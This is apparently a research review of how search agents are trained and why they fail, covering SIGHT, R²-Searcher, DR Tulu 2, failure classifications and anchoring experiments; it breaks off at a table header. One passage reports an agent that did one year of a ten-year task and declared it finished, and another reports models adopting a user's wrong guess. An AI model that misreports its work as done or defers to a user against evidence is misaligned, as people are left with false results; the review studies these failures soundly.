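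To test longer chains, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 select 809 questions that it judged to need at least three hops. ARPO, in the table below, also branches runs during training, but does so where the model is uncertain.

| Method | Exact match (%) | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 25.36 | 3.42 |
| ARPO | 30.46 | 2.71 |
| SIGHT | 31.98 | 2.21 |

SIGHT answered about 54 more questions correctly than Search-R1 and made a third fewer calls. Its lead over ARPO is only about 12 questions, which could be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues interpret this pattern as support for their idea that weaker agents have "tunnel vision", in which a poor early search leads to a series of redundant ones. However, an average of 2.21 calls is less than one per hop. The agent may have found two facts in one search, remembered some of them, or given up early, and the averages don't distinguish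 these cases. Some questions may also have fewer hops than GPT-5.2 estimated, since a quarter of them come from HotpotQA, whose bridge questions link just two articles.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from information gain. Across four multi-hop benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter version of SIGHT scored 33.4%, compared with 28.4% for Search-R1. Removing the branching lowered SIGHT's score by 0.9 points, and removing the hints by 1.7. Other differences in training may explain part of the five-point lead.

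In one example run, the agent had to find the birth date of the director of the 2010 film *Insidious*. It identified James Wan, and its next search returned the date, 26 February 1977. It then received an incorrect hint that the search had not produced the answer. The agent repeated the search, got an empty result, and only then gave the correct date. Zhong and colleagues present the run as an example of the hints working well together, but it also shows an agent responding to false feedback when the answer was already in its context.

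### R²-Searcher: judging whether a search worked

SIGHT's program decides during training whether a search was useful, whereas *R2-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to make that judgement itself. The paper distinguishes correct retrieval, in which the latest result contains every fact needed to answer the current query, from correct reasoning, in which the agent picks out those facts and uses them.

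After each search, the agent splits its query into parts, such as people, actions and times, and writes down what the documents contain about each part. It then labels the result sufficient, insufficient or mismatched. If the result is sufficient, the agent answers. If some facts are missing, the result is insufficient and the agent searches for the rest. If all the facts are missing, the result is mismatched and the agent makes the query more specific. For the query "Norwick Trials curator", a record that gives only the curator's delegation might be insufficient, while one about the organizing committee would be mismatched.

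Zhang and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,617 examples that a larger model had helped write, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A wrong answer loses 0.1 if it doesn't appear in the agent's notes and another 0.1 if the agent searched only once. Badly formatted runs lose 0.1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

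The agent averaged 38.1% exact match on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.2% for the best earlier method and 31.0% for Search-R1. Zhang and colleagues also measured searching and reasoning separately. They counted a search as successful if the documents contained the reference answer, and reasoning as successful if the answer was in the agent's notes and the final answer had an F1 score of at least 10%.

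| Version | Exact match (%) | Search success (%) | Reasoning success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R²-Searcher | 38.1 | 58.0 | 43.3 |
| Imitation of examples only | 16.2 | 39.2 | 20.5 |
| Without labelling search results | 35.7 | 51.2 | 37.1 |
| Without the penalty for a single search | 33.2 | 47.9 | 35.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved both skills, as did the agent's judgements about its results. But the small penalty for giving up after one search contributed twice as much to accuracy as those judgements did, so the agent may have learned largely to keep searching.

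The two success measures are also much looser than the definitions they stand for. They check for the final answer rather than the facts each hop requires, and a common answer such as "England" can appear in an irrelevant document. They also don't show whether the agent was right when it labelled a result insufficient or mismatched.

### DR Tulu 2: making practice cheap

R²-Searcher makes about two searches per question. Agents need far more training to learn longer runs, because successes are rarer and a single reward has to cover more steps. If every search during training goes through a paid web service, the cost rises quickly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained an earlier agent, *DR Tulu* (2025), first on example runs and then by reinforcement learning with web search. Search fees alone came to about $5,000 for one training run, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, which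 also reports about 10 million queries in a typical training run.

In *DR Tulu 2*, released in December 2026, Chen, Faria and colleagues moved the practice to a local copy of part of the web. Their system, DR-Anything, starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An existing research agent explores the collection from each seed and uses what it finds to write a question and a verifier, meaning the criteria for grading an answer. The agent in training doesn't see these findings.

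DR-Anything then builds a collection of documents for the agent to search. A collection with only the documents behind each question would be too easy to search and would return nothing useful for most other queries. The system therefore simulates the queries an agent is likely to make, downloads matching web pages once and adds them to the collection. The environments are "simulated" in that the search engine is a local substitute.

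Chen and colleagues built three such environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature. In their comparison with training on the live web, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time a run spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. The lower fees and shorter waits also made longer practice runs feasible. The agent could make up to 150 tool calls with a context of 128,000 tokens, whereas some earlier open agents trained with as few as 10 calls.

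Chen and colleagues found that an agent trained on a local copy did no worse on the live web, even though it could have come to depend on the copy's peculiarities. On the live web, the untrained model scored 27.5%, a model trained with live search scored 35.4%, and one trained in simulation scored 38.2%. With the same training questions, adding the downloaded pages also worked better than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

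Surprisingly, training with a weaker search tool produced a more persistent agent that scored higher on the live web, possibly because a strong tool often finds the answer at once and gives the agent little practice in recovering from failed searches. The lack of practice could also help explain why the model trained in simulation did slightly better than the one trained on the live web.

Chen and colleagues trained the final model, the 4-billion-parameter DR-Tulu2-4B, from Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning alone, without example runs from a stronger model. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 49.3%, according to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), a French news summary. The best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6%. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times the size of DR-Tulu2-4B, scored less than a percentage point higher than it did.

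DR-Tulu2-4B set a new record for open research agents on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 53.1%, just below the record of 53.6%. It scored 57.8% on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research. On BrowseComp it scored 44.6%, about half the score OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 Pro. Training on science and finance also improved results in other fields, which suggests that some of what the model learned was a general way of searching rather than subject knowledge.

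### What the agents learned

When researchers test the same model with the same tools before and after training, a higher score is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show how. The model may write better queries, search more often, read more carefully or simply phrase its answers in the expected way. The last effect can be large with exact-match scoring. In Zhong and colleagues' tests without search, reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 0.08% to 26.38%. Jin and colleagues got 18.1% from an untrained model of the same type and size, so most of the increase probably reflects the form of the answers rather than new knowledge or better reasoning.

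Scores for the same method also vary between laboratories. Search-R1 with the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 8.8% on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, in Jin and colleagues' paper and 25.6% in Zhang and colleagues'. That gap is bigger than most of the improvements these papers report, so a lead of one or two points over another method means little without repeated training runs.

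None of the main results measure how agents revise a hypothesis or deal with contradictory sources. Jin and colleagues report accuracy, response length and the number of searches, and Zhong and colleagues report accuracy and tool calls. The headline results for DR Tulu 2 are accuracy, cost and speed. R²-Searcher comes closest, because its agent has to judge whether a search failed and change the next query in response. But an agent can change its queries without giving up a belief, for example by making its search for Meridian Analytics more and more specific without ever questioning whether Kalvane was the curator.

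Rewards for the final answer also give no separate credit for revising a hypothesis. An agent that first believes Kalvane was the curator, then finds the delegation record and changes its answer to Cobalt Laboratories, receives the same reward as an agent that never made the mistake. If it corrects the curator but then fails to find the founding record, it receives no reward under Search-R1's rule, even though the correction was sound. Reinforcement learning can still encourage revision if changing course often leads to right answers, and some newer reward models, covered in a later section, check how an agent handles conflicting sources.

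Testing whether training improves hypothesis revision would require a different experiment. Researchers could give the trained and untrained models the same history, ending with a wrong hypothesis and a document that refutes it, and count how often each model drops both the hypothesis and the conclusions that depend on it.

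## Studies of recorded searches: where long chains fail

Researchers can review the trajectories of failed searches to find where each one went wrong. This requires a rule for what counts as a mistake, and different rules lead to very different explanations of why agents fail.

### Six agents on the same 830 questions

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents built on open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. All six used the same ReAct harness and search tool. Each search returned extracts from five documents, and a second tool opened a document in full. A run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes.

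Of the benchmark's six or so evidence documents per question, about three are gold documents, which contain or imply the answer.

| Agent | Correct (%) | Gold documents found (%) | Runs without an answer (%) | Median searches | Median context (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 12.8 | 33 | 86 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 38.0 | 30 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 1.3 | 19 | 66 |
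| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 21 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 22 | 68 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 9.8 | 14 | 52 |

The least accurate agent made the most searches, and the most accurate made the fewest. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of evidence found within 25 searches, but only 0.16 with the average amount of context used. A correlation of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.

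The correlation between accuracy and context use is not robust, because it covers only six agents and uses mean context, which a few very long runs can inflate. With the medians in the table, the correlation is about −0.8, so the more accurate agents typically used less context.

Comparing agents on the same question gives stronger evidence because it holds difficulty constant. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. The low accuracy without a gold document suggests that agents rarely answered from memory alone.

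The gap doesn't prove that agents always found the gold document before they had an answer, though. An agent that already suspects the right answer can search for it by name, and the search will turn up the document. Liu and colleagues accept that their data can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge that improves the queries.

### Documents never found and documents not used

Liu and colleagues sort failures by a simple rule. If no gold document ever appeared in the agent's results, the failure is a retrieval gap. If at least one did, it is a utilization gap. A program can apply the rule without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Each gap has two subtypes:

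| Failure | What the agent found |
|---|---|
| Directional retrieval gap | No evidence documents |
| Last-hop retrieval gap | Some evidence, but no gold documents |
| Boundary utilization gap | Some of the gold documents |
| True extraction failure | All of the gold documents |

The names describe which documents the searches returned, which may not show where the agent went wrong. In the scripted Norwick run that ends at Meridian Analytics, the first search returns the delegation record, which is evidence, but the agent never reaches the founding record. The run would count as a last-hop gap, although the agent went wrong at the first hop by following Kalvane. The delegation record would count as found, although the agent never opened it.

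Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of failures for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Of each agent's retrieval gaps, 55–67% were directional, meaning the agent had found no evidence at all.

These totals include runs that ended without an answer. When Liu and colleagues excluded those runs, the share of retrieval gaps fell from 57% to 39% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48% to 24% for Kimi. They say Tongyi's share fell because its unfinished runs had often already found a gold document, but excluding such runs would have raised the share. Judging by the figures, about 60% of Tongyi's unfinished runs had found none. When these two agents gave a wrong answer, they had usually seen a gold document first.

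All six agents used the same search tool, but they found between 52% and 79% of the gold documents. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents' queries, not the tool, cause the retrieval gaps. Queries do explain why the agents differ, but a better tool could still help all of them, as it helped every model in the earlier BrowseComp-Plus experiments.

Some utilization gaps may come from answer formatting rather than failed reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared wrong answers with the reference answers character by character. For Kimi, GLM and Qwen, they attributed 18–20% of wrong answers to formatting because the text was so similar to the reference, and they expect that cleaning up the answers would recover roughly that share.

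This is probably too optimistic. On their scale, 1 means identical, and anything from 0.6 upwards counts as a formatting or other minor difference. The years "1814" and "1815" score 0.75, so a wrong year would count as a minor difference. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and it would probably have accepted one that differed only in capitalization.

### Why failed searches run long

To see when agents find evidence, Liu and colleagues divided each run into episodes. An episode is one search plus any documents the agent opens before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5–93.6% of episodes added no new evidence document.

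Much of this is unavoidable. Each question has about six evidence documents, so only about six searches in a run of 30 can add one, and the other 80% would be counted as adding nothing even if the agent searched perfectly. The measure also doesn't count eliminating a candidate as progress. An agent that finds that Texas doesn't fit a set of clues has learned something, even if it hasn't found an evidence document.

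Runs that ended in a wrong answer had 1.9–2.9 times as many episodes as those that ended in a right one, but their last new evidence document came only 0.6–6.7 episodes later. Most of the extra episodes therefore produced no new evidence. In a typical run, gpt-oss-120b continued for 19 episodes after its last new evidence, while GLM 5.1 continued for one.

An agent keeps searching when it hasn't found the answer, so wrong answers can come after long searches even if the searching didn't cause them. Suppose that on most questions, each search has a 10% chance of finding the answer, and on the rest it has no chance. The agent stops when it finds the answer or after 40 searches. Its correct runs will average about nine searches and its wrong runs will all have 40, although no search did any harm.

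Liu and colleagues also interpret high search volume as a symptom of a failing run. When agents disagreed on a question, those that answered correctly made on average 14 fewer searches than the others. Comparing agents on the same question controls for its difficulty, but an agent that is struggling will still search for longer.

A strict limit on searches would save effort but lose some right answers. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 would keep 86–92% of each agent's right answers, assuming that an agent made to stop early still gives the answer it would have reached later. The agent in the invented example would keep 89%. A limit or a better stopping rule can shorten a hopeless search, but neither can help the agent choose better searches.

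### Repeated queries

An agent can waste searches by asking the same thing again. Liu and colleagues measure this with Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words $A$ and $B$ in two consecutive queries:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is the number of words that two queries share, divided by the number of different words across both. "Norwick Trials curator" and "Norwick Trials organizing committee" share two of five words, for a score of 0.4. A score of at least 0.85 counts as a repeat, and a score below 0.25 counts as a change of direction.

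gpt-oss-120b repeated itself on 5.0% of its moves from one query to the next, while no other agent did so on more than 1.5%. Agents that repeated themselves more were generally less accurate, but this pattern depends heavily on one weak agent. The link between repeating a query and failing to find gold documents was no longer statistically significant once general differences between agents were controlled for.

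The measure also misses reworded queries. "Norwick Trials curator" and "who curated the Norwick Trials" score 0.33, although they mean the same thing, so redundant querying is probably more common than measured.

Kimi changed direction on 70% of its moves, more than any other agent, and had the second-highest accuracy, so changing direction often was not a sign of a weak agent. Stronger agents differed from weaker ones in how often a new direction led to evidence.

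About one in nine of Tongyi DeepResearch's searches never reached the search tool, because the model writes its queries as a list and the harness accepted only a single string. This fault in the setup had looked like a habit of the model, and it may have lowered the model's score.

### The wrong bird and the missing author

Two questions show what can happen when an agent settles on a candidate early. In the first, the agent must name the state bird of a state that fits four clues: the fifth-tallest capital building, population growth of 2.1%, the year its governor married, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state is Idaho, so the answer is the mountain bluebird.

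GLM 5.1 read the border clue as allowing a state outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand, in northern India, reinterpreted every remaining clue to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and capitals against the clues, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, until it reached Idaho. GLM made 38 searches and Kimi made 37. GLM already had reason to drop its hypothesis, because some clues fitted Uttarakhand badly, so more searching of the same kind would probably not have helped.

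On the second question, settling early worked. The chain required identifying the author of a 2020 article, who had been interviewed by the co-creator of an audio work connected with Tribeca. GLM identified the interviewer first, then added and removed search terms until it found the author, Anjuan Simmons, and finished after 37 searches. Kimi guessed at other parts of the chain, trying the game *Animal Crossing* and the life skill of patience. It changed direction 54 times and used up its budget after 90 searches without finding the author.

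Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a contrast, so we can't tell from them how often each habit helps. Of all 830 questions, GLM was right and Kimi wrong on 109, while Kimi was right and GLM wrong on 68. Neither way of searching was better on every question, and GLM's higher total may come from other differences between the models.

### The same pattern on the open web

These results might be due to the fixed collection alone, so Liu and colleagues repeated the study with live web search on 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. Four agents completed the test within the budget. The live web has no marked gold documents, so a language model judged whether the facts an agent had gathered were enough to answer the question.

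GLM 5.1 again scored highest, at 64.0%, and made the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the most, 81 per question, and scored 61.5%. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 42.5% and Qwen3.5 scored 30.5%. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions on which the agent had gathered enough facts, and at 0.12 with the number of calls. Four agents are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern is the same.

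On the open web, retrieval gaps accounted for 68–88% of errors, a larger share than on BrowseComp-Plus. Part of the increase may come from a change in how failures were classified. On BrowseComp-Plus, a failure counted as a utilization gap if the agent had retrieved at least one gold document, whereas on the open web the agent had to have gathered everything it needed.

### Other ways to classify failures

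Several other studies sort failures into categories, for somewhat different tasks. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects failed runs by eight open-weight models on five search benchmarks and assigns each run one root cause. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers both agents that look for a single answer and agents that write reports. *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about images, where an agent may have to start from a company logo on a shipping container. In *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), agents search the files on a person's computer.

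| Study | Sample | Who assigned the labels | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 2,000 failed runs | A program, using the marked documents | No gold document found (48–64%, depending on the agent) |
| Liang and colleagues | 1,243 failed runs | One annotator per run, with suggestions from a language model | Mishandled candidate answers (27%) |
| Yu and colleagues | About 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks | GPT-5 | On BrowseComp, ineffective queries (47 and 41 of 100 tasks for two models) |
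| He and colleagues | 320 failed runs | Three experts per run | Wrong or missing starting point in the image (27.5%) |
| Yang, Tian and colleagues | One worked example | The researchers | No counts |

The studies agree that many searches start in the wrong place and stay there. Wrong starting points were the largest group of failures in VistaHop, followed by cases where agents drifted to similar names or relied on evidence that didn't support the link they needed (24.1%). *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp to the stage before the agent has found a reliable direction, though other stages are the main source of failures on other benchmarks. In an example from HippoCamp, a user asks what they usually do each week for their health, and a simple search system retrieves Walmart's annual report, probably because company filings also mention health.

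Stopping too early is another recurring failure, but how often it happens depends on the model and the task. In Yu and colleagues' tests on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese search questions, GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 tasks and MiroThinker-30B, a model trained for research, on only one. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in office work. An agent asked to analyse the hit songs of the 1940s, one year at a time, completed 1940, noted that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task finished after 66 turns.

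Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's rate of tool-call errors and its success rate. For most models, however, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them. Both results could hold if difficult tasks produce more tool errors and also more failures for other reasons. Error messages can also help an agent learn how a tool works. Calling a tool that doesn't exist was probably more harmful than other errors, but the leading models rarely did it.

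Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. MiroThinker made a tool error in 72% of its steps on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, but still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, it made errors in only 25% of its steps but answered 17% of the questions correctly.

Of these studies, only the one by Yu and colleagues has an error category for contradictory sources. GPT-5 assigned it to 10 of 100 reports from one system and 23 from another. Only three of those 33 reports had no other type of error. The category also includes relying too heavily on one source, so these counts don't show how often an agent found a contradiction and ignored it.

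### Where the labels depend on the annotator

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether agents mostly fail to find evidence or fail to use it. Liu and colleagues found retrieval gaps in about half to two-thirds of failures. Liang and colleagues attributed only 22.8% of failures to a gap in search coverage and concluded that most failures are not retrieval failures. Yang, Tian and colleagues also placed the main bottleneck after retrieval.

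Different rules for classifying failures can explain much of the gap between the two studies. Suppose an agent settles on Kalvane and never searches for Hollman. Liu and colleagues' program would record a retrieval gap because the agent retrieved no gold document. Liang and colleagues look for the earliest decision that set the agent on the wrong path, so they would probably label the same run "candidate mismanagement", their term for failing to compare, keep or update candidate answers properly. They would probably label the Himalayan bird case "constraint neglect", which includes explaining away a clue that doesn't fit and accounts for another 19.1% of their cases.

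In Liang and colleagues' failed runs, the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word only 25.0% of the time, which brings their results closer to the other study's. The share of these runs with enough evidence could be higher, because some answers can be worded differently or need a calculation. But many of the failures they attribute to poor use of evidence probably also lacked a document with the answer.

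Selection may also have affected the results. Liang and colleagues kept only failures that an annotator could explain from the record. This filter may have removed some coverage gaps because, unlike bad inferences, questions the agent never asked do not appear in the record.

The mix of failures varies with how much an agent searches. In Liang and colleagues' sample, coverage gaps caused 29–33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16–19% for those that searched most. These are shares of failures, so they don't show whether more searching reduced the total number.

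It is often unknown how consistently people apply such categories. In VistaHop, three experts labelled every run independently, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With categories of these sizes, that means any two experts chose the same label about 85% of the time. Liang and colleagues had only one person label each run, so they couldn't measure agreement between people. Their best automatic system chose the same root cause as the annotator in 55% of cases.

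The labels in Yu and colleagues' study have a different weakness. GPT-5 was given the correct answer and told to call a run successful only if the agent had found every part of that answer. For MiroThinker on BrowseComp, the share of runs without errors and the share of right answers were both 17%. Yu and colleagues treat the close match between the two measures as support for their categories, but GPT-5's instructions made a match likely. The two measures differ for GPT-5-mini on XBench-DeepSearch, which answered 41% of questions correctly but had only 19% of its runs labelled free of errors. GPT-5 must therefore have marked errors in at least 22 runs that ended in the right answer.

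A labeling rule can determine a study's result in advance. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every repetition of an unsuccessful query as a step that contributed to failure, so their labels can't serve as evidence that repeating queries causes failure.

### Why records alone cannot establish cause

An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Judging its importance requires knowing how often the same error occurs in successful runs, which most of these studies leave out. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs, both failed and successful, and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with any of several rarer errors, such as missing a check or committing to an early candidate, failed more often.

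Even comparing failed runs with successful ones may not show that an error caused the failure, because a hard question can cause both. For example, its clues may lead an agent to the wrong candidate, and its gold document may be so obscure that the agent would have missed it even with the right candidate.

Annotators also judge with hindsight. *AgentRx* (2026) defines the critical step as the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover, so annotators can identify it only after the run has ended. If GLM had reconsidered Uttarakhand on its last turn and answered correctly, its early misreading would no longer have been critical. Liang and colleagues define the critical step as one whose correction would have put the right answer within reach, which requires the annotator to imagine a run that never took place.

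Researchers can test whether a particular step caused a search to fail by changing the run at that step. Liang and colleagues did this with 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6 on LiveBrowseComp, a set of questions about recent facts. GPT-5.5 read each record, without the correct answer, and identified the critical step. The harness then restarted Kimi from that step with specific advice from GPT-5.5, which corrected 17.4% of the runs. Restarting from the beginning corrected 9.4%, and restarting from the same step with only a general instruction to reconsider corrected 5.6%. The pattern was similar for a smaller model.

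The comparison shows that specific advice helped and that going back to the suspected step was not enough by itself. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had found the cause of the original failure, since good advice might help at many points in a run. To test whether it had, researchers would have to give the same advice at other steps, or correct only the suspected step.

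## Experiments on forming, testing and abandoning hypotheses

Records alone can't establish whether an agent answered wrongly because it held on to a wrong candidate answer. Experiments get closer by giving an agent the same question twice and changing one thing, such as the order of the search results or a guess in the prompt. Several use designs from psychology.

### Choosing a test that could fail

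In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted. They proposed other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, as they would for any other triple that fits their guess. Only a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow. The six people who named the right rule at their first attempt had made, on average, 1.79 tests that didn't fit their current guess for every test that did, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

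*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a game for language models. Each game opens with a triple that fits four rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. A program checks whether each proposed triple fits the model's latest guess.

One game opens with the triple 97, 67, 37, which fits four candidate rules: "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". If the model guesses "all prime" and proposes 89, 59, 29, it learns nothing, because that triple also fits all four rules and the answer will be yes whichever one is hidden. The triple 2, 3, 10 violates the guess and fits only two of the four rules. A yes leaves "all positive" and "contains a prime", while a no leaves "all prime" and "never increasing".

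Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on games in which the model had to find a hidden rule. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eleven set-ups. In every set-up, most proposals fitted the model's own guess at the rule, and only 12–42% contradicted it. The models found the rule in 6–73% of games.

They also tried two instructions that help people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. The "dual-goal" version asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED, so a triple that doesn't fit the DAX rule becomes an example of MED instead of just a "no". The table covers the six set-ups with reasoning.

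| Model | Rule found (%): no instruction | Opposites | Dual goal | Tests that broke the guess (%): no instruction | Opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 40 | 13 | 26 | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 48 | 58 | 16 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 60 | 12 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35 | 46 | 50 | 24 | 32 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 58 | 27 | 27 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 78 | 40 | 43 | 43 |

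The instructions to think in opposites and to pursue a dual goal both helped every model in the table, and average success rose from 42% to about 56%. That average excludes the five set-ups without reasoning, where thinking in opposites raised success by six percentage points and the dual goal lowered it by six.

It is less clear that success rose because the models tried harder to refute their guesses. Models that refuted their guesses more often found more rules. But switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while the share of tests that refuted its guess fell from 33% to 12%, so reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by improving the guesses. In an easier version of the game, where the models saw a list of equally likely rules, thinking in opposites doubled the ratio of refuting tests for the two larger Qwen3 models, but one model's success rate did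 not change and the other's rose by two percentage points. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the easier version left little room for improvement, although the models still failed about a fifth of the games.

The ratio also misclassifies some good tests. For example, given the same opening triple, a model might guess "all positive" and then propose 10, 8, 4. This counts as a confirming test because it fits the guess, yet it splits the four rules exactly in half. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made the general point in 1987 that when a guess is too broad, the tests that can refute it are those that fit it. Some rules in the test set are narrow, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1", although Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. A better measure would be whether the answer to a test could distinguish between the remaining rules.

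Training can make the habit last without the instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed while thinking in opposites, and its success rate without any instruction rose from 41% to 64%. Its success rate also rose from 57% to 77% on a task it had not trained on, working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller Qwen3-8B barely improved on that task, but it got better at retrying mathematics problems after being told that its answer was wrong. It solved 60% of one competition's problems within five retries, up from 33%.

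The number game is an easy setting for testing hypotheses because the feedback is always true. A search agent's query is also a kind of test, but it returns a list of documents, some of which may be false, and the agent has to decide which ones to open.

### Which result comes first

Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 1,000 generated collections like the one containing the Norwick Trials. They used 200 for each of three main experiments and the other 400 for a variation on the first. The first experiment tests the effect of the order of search results. The agent has three tool calls to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Its first page of results lists a record naming Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, a record naming Maren Morrow, an incorrect one, and an irrelevant document. The two conditions differ only in whether Ashdown's record or Morrow's comes first.

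Putting the wrong record first made nine of the ten models give the wrong name more often, with increases from 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The tenth, Anthropic's Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence in the prompt, with no searching, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order (7.5 points).

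The two conditions differ in how much the agent sees as well as in whether it searches, so the results don't establish that searching itself makes agents gullible. Each collection holds three records for the right name and two for the wrong one. A model with all five in its prompt can see the majority. An agent that spends one of its three calls on a search can open only two documents, often one for each name. In one logged run, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened one of each, reported that the records conflicted and named nobody. That is a sensible response to a tie, and Haiku gave it in 64% of its runs. GLM-5 did so in 89%, which helps explain its small effect. The experiment does show that other models broke the tie by position, which is not evidence of which record is reliable.

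Claude Opus 5 went wrong when it didn't read enough, while GPT-5.6 Sol mostly went wrong after reading the correction. When the wrong record came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. Sol opened the right record in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name, "Morrow", in 69% of them.

### Ten steps down a dead end

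In the second experiment, Xiao and Yu used the Norwick collections to test whether agents stay on a path because they have already worked on it. They gave the agent a history of ten invented steps along the false trail, with real results from the search tool. For comparison, other runs began with no history, or with ten steps of the same length and format through irrelevant documents. They counted an agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its later searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

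Without a history, Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every run. After the irrelevant history it did so in 87% of runs, and after the dead end in only 23.5%. So 13 points of the drop came from having a long history at all, and 63.5 points from what the history contained. Seven of the other eight models showed much smaller effects of the dead end, between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and MiniMax showed none. (Fable 5 sat this one out, because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.)

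Xiao and Yu also gave agents a written summary of the same dead-end steps, described either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. They found no detectable difference in any model. If anything, Qwen3-Next changed course less when the work was described as someone else's. These results are evidence against a sunk-cost effect, in which an agent would persist because the effort was its own.

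Two simpler explanations remain possible. The dead-end history contains names that look like leads, while the irrelevant history was built to contain none, so the comparison controls for length but not for the presence of apparent leads. The dead-end history also closes with a user message asking the agent to continue "from where you left off", and a model that takes this literally will continue the same search.

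In a further test without any invented history, the search tool favoured the dead end for the agent's first five searches and then returned to normal. Qwen3-Next's main problem was that its runs ended too early. Only 25 of its 200 runs reached a normal search, but it changed strategy in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached a normal search in 199 runs and changed strategy in 85% of them.

### A wrong guess from the user

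In the third experiment, the user adds a guess to the question of who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, saying, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The right answer is Dagny Vantiel. Each collection has three documents for each name. First-hand records from the time support Vantiel, while later records credit Corvane. The agent has eight tool calls.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, while six other models lost between 15 and 43.5 points. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of its empty responses. In the table, each arrow runs from the result with no guess to the result with a wrong guess, and counter-evidence means a document that supports the right name.

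| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Runs that found counter-evidence (%) | Runs that opened it (%) | Wrong name given after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
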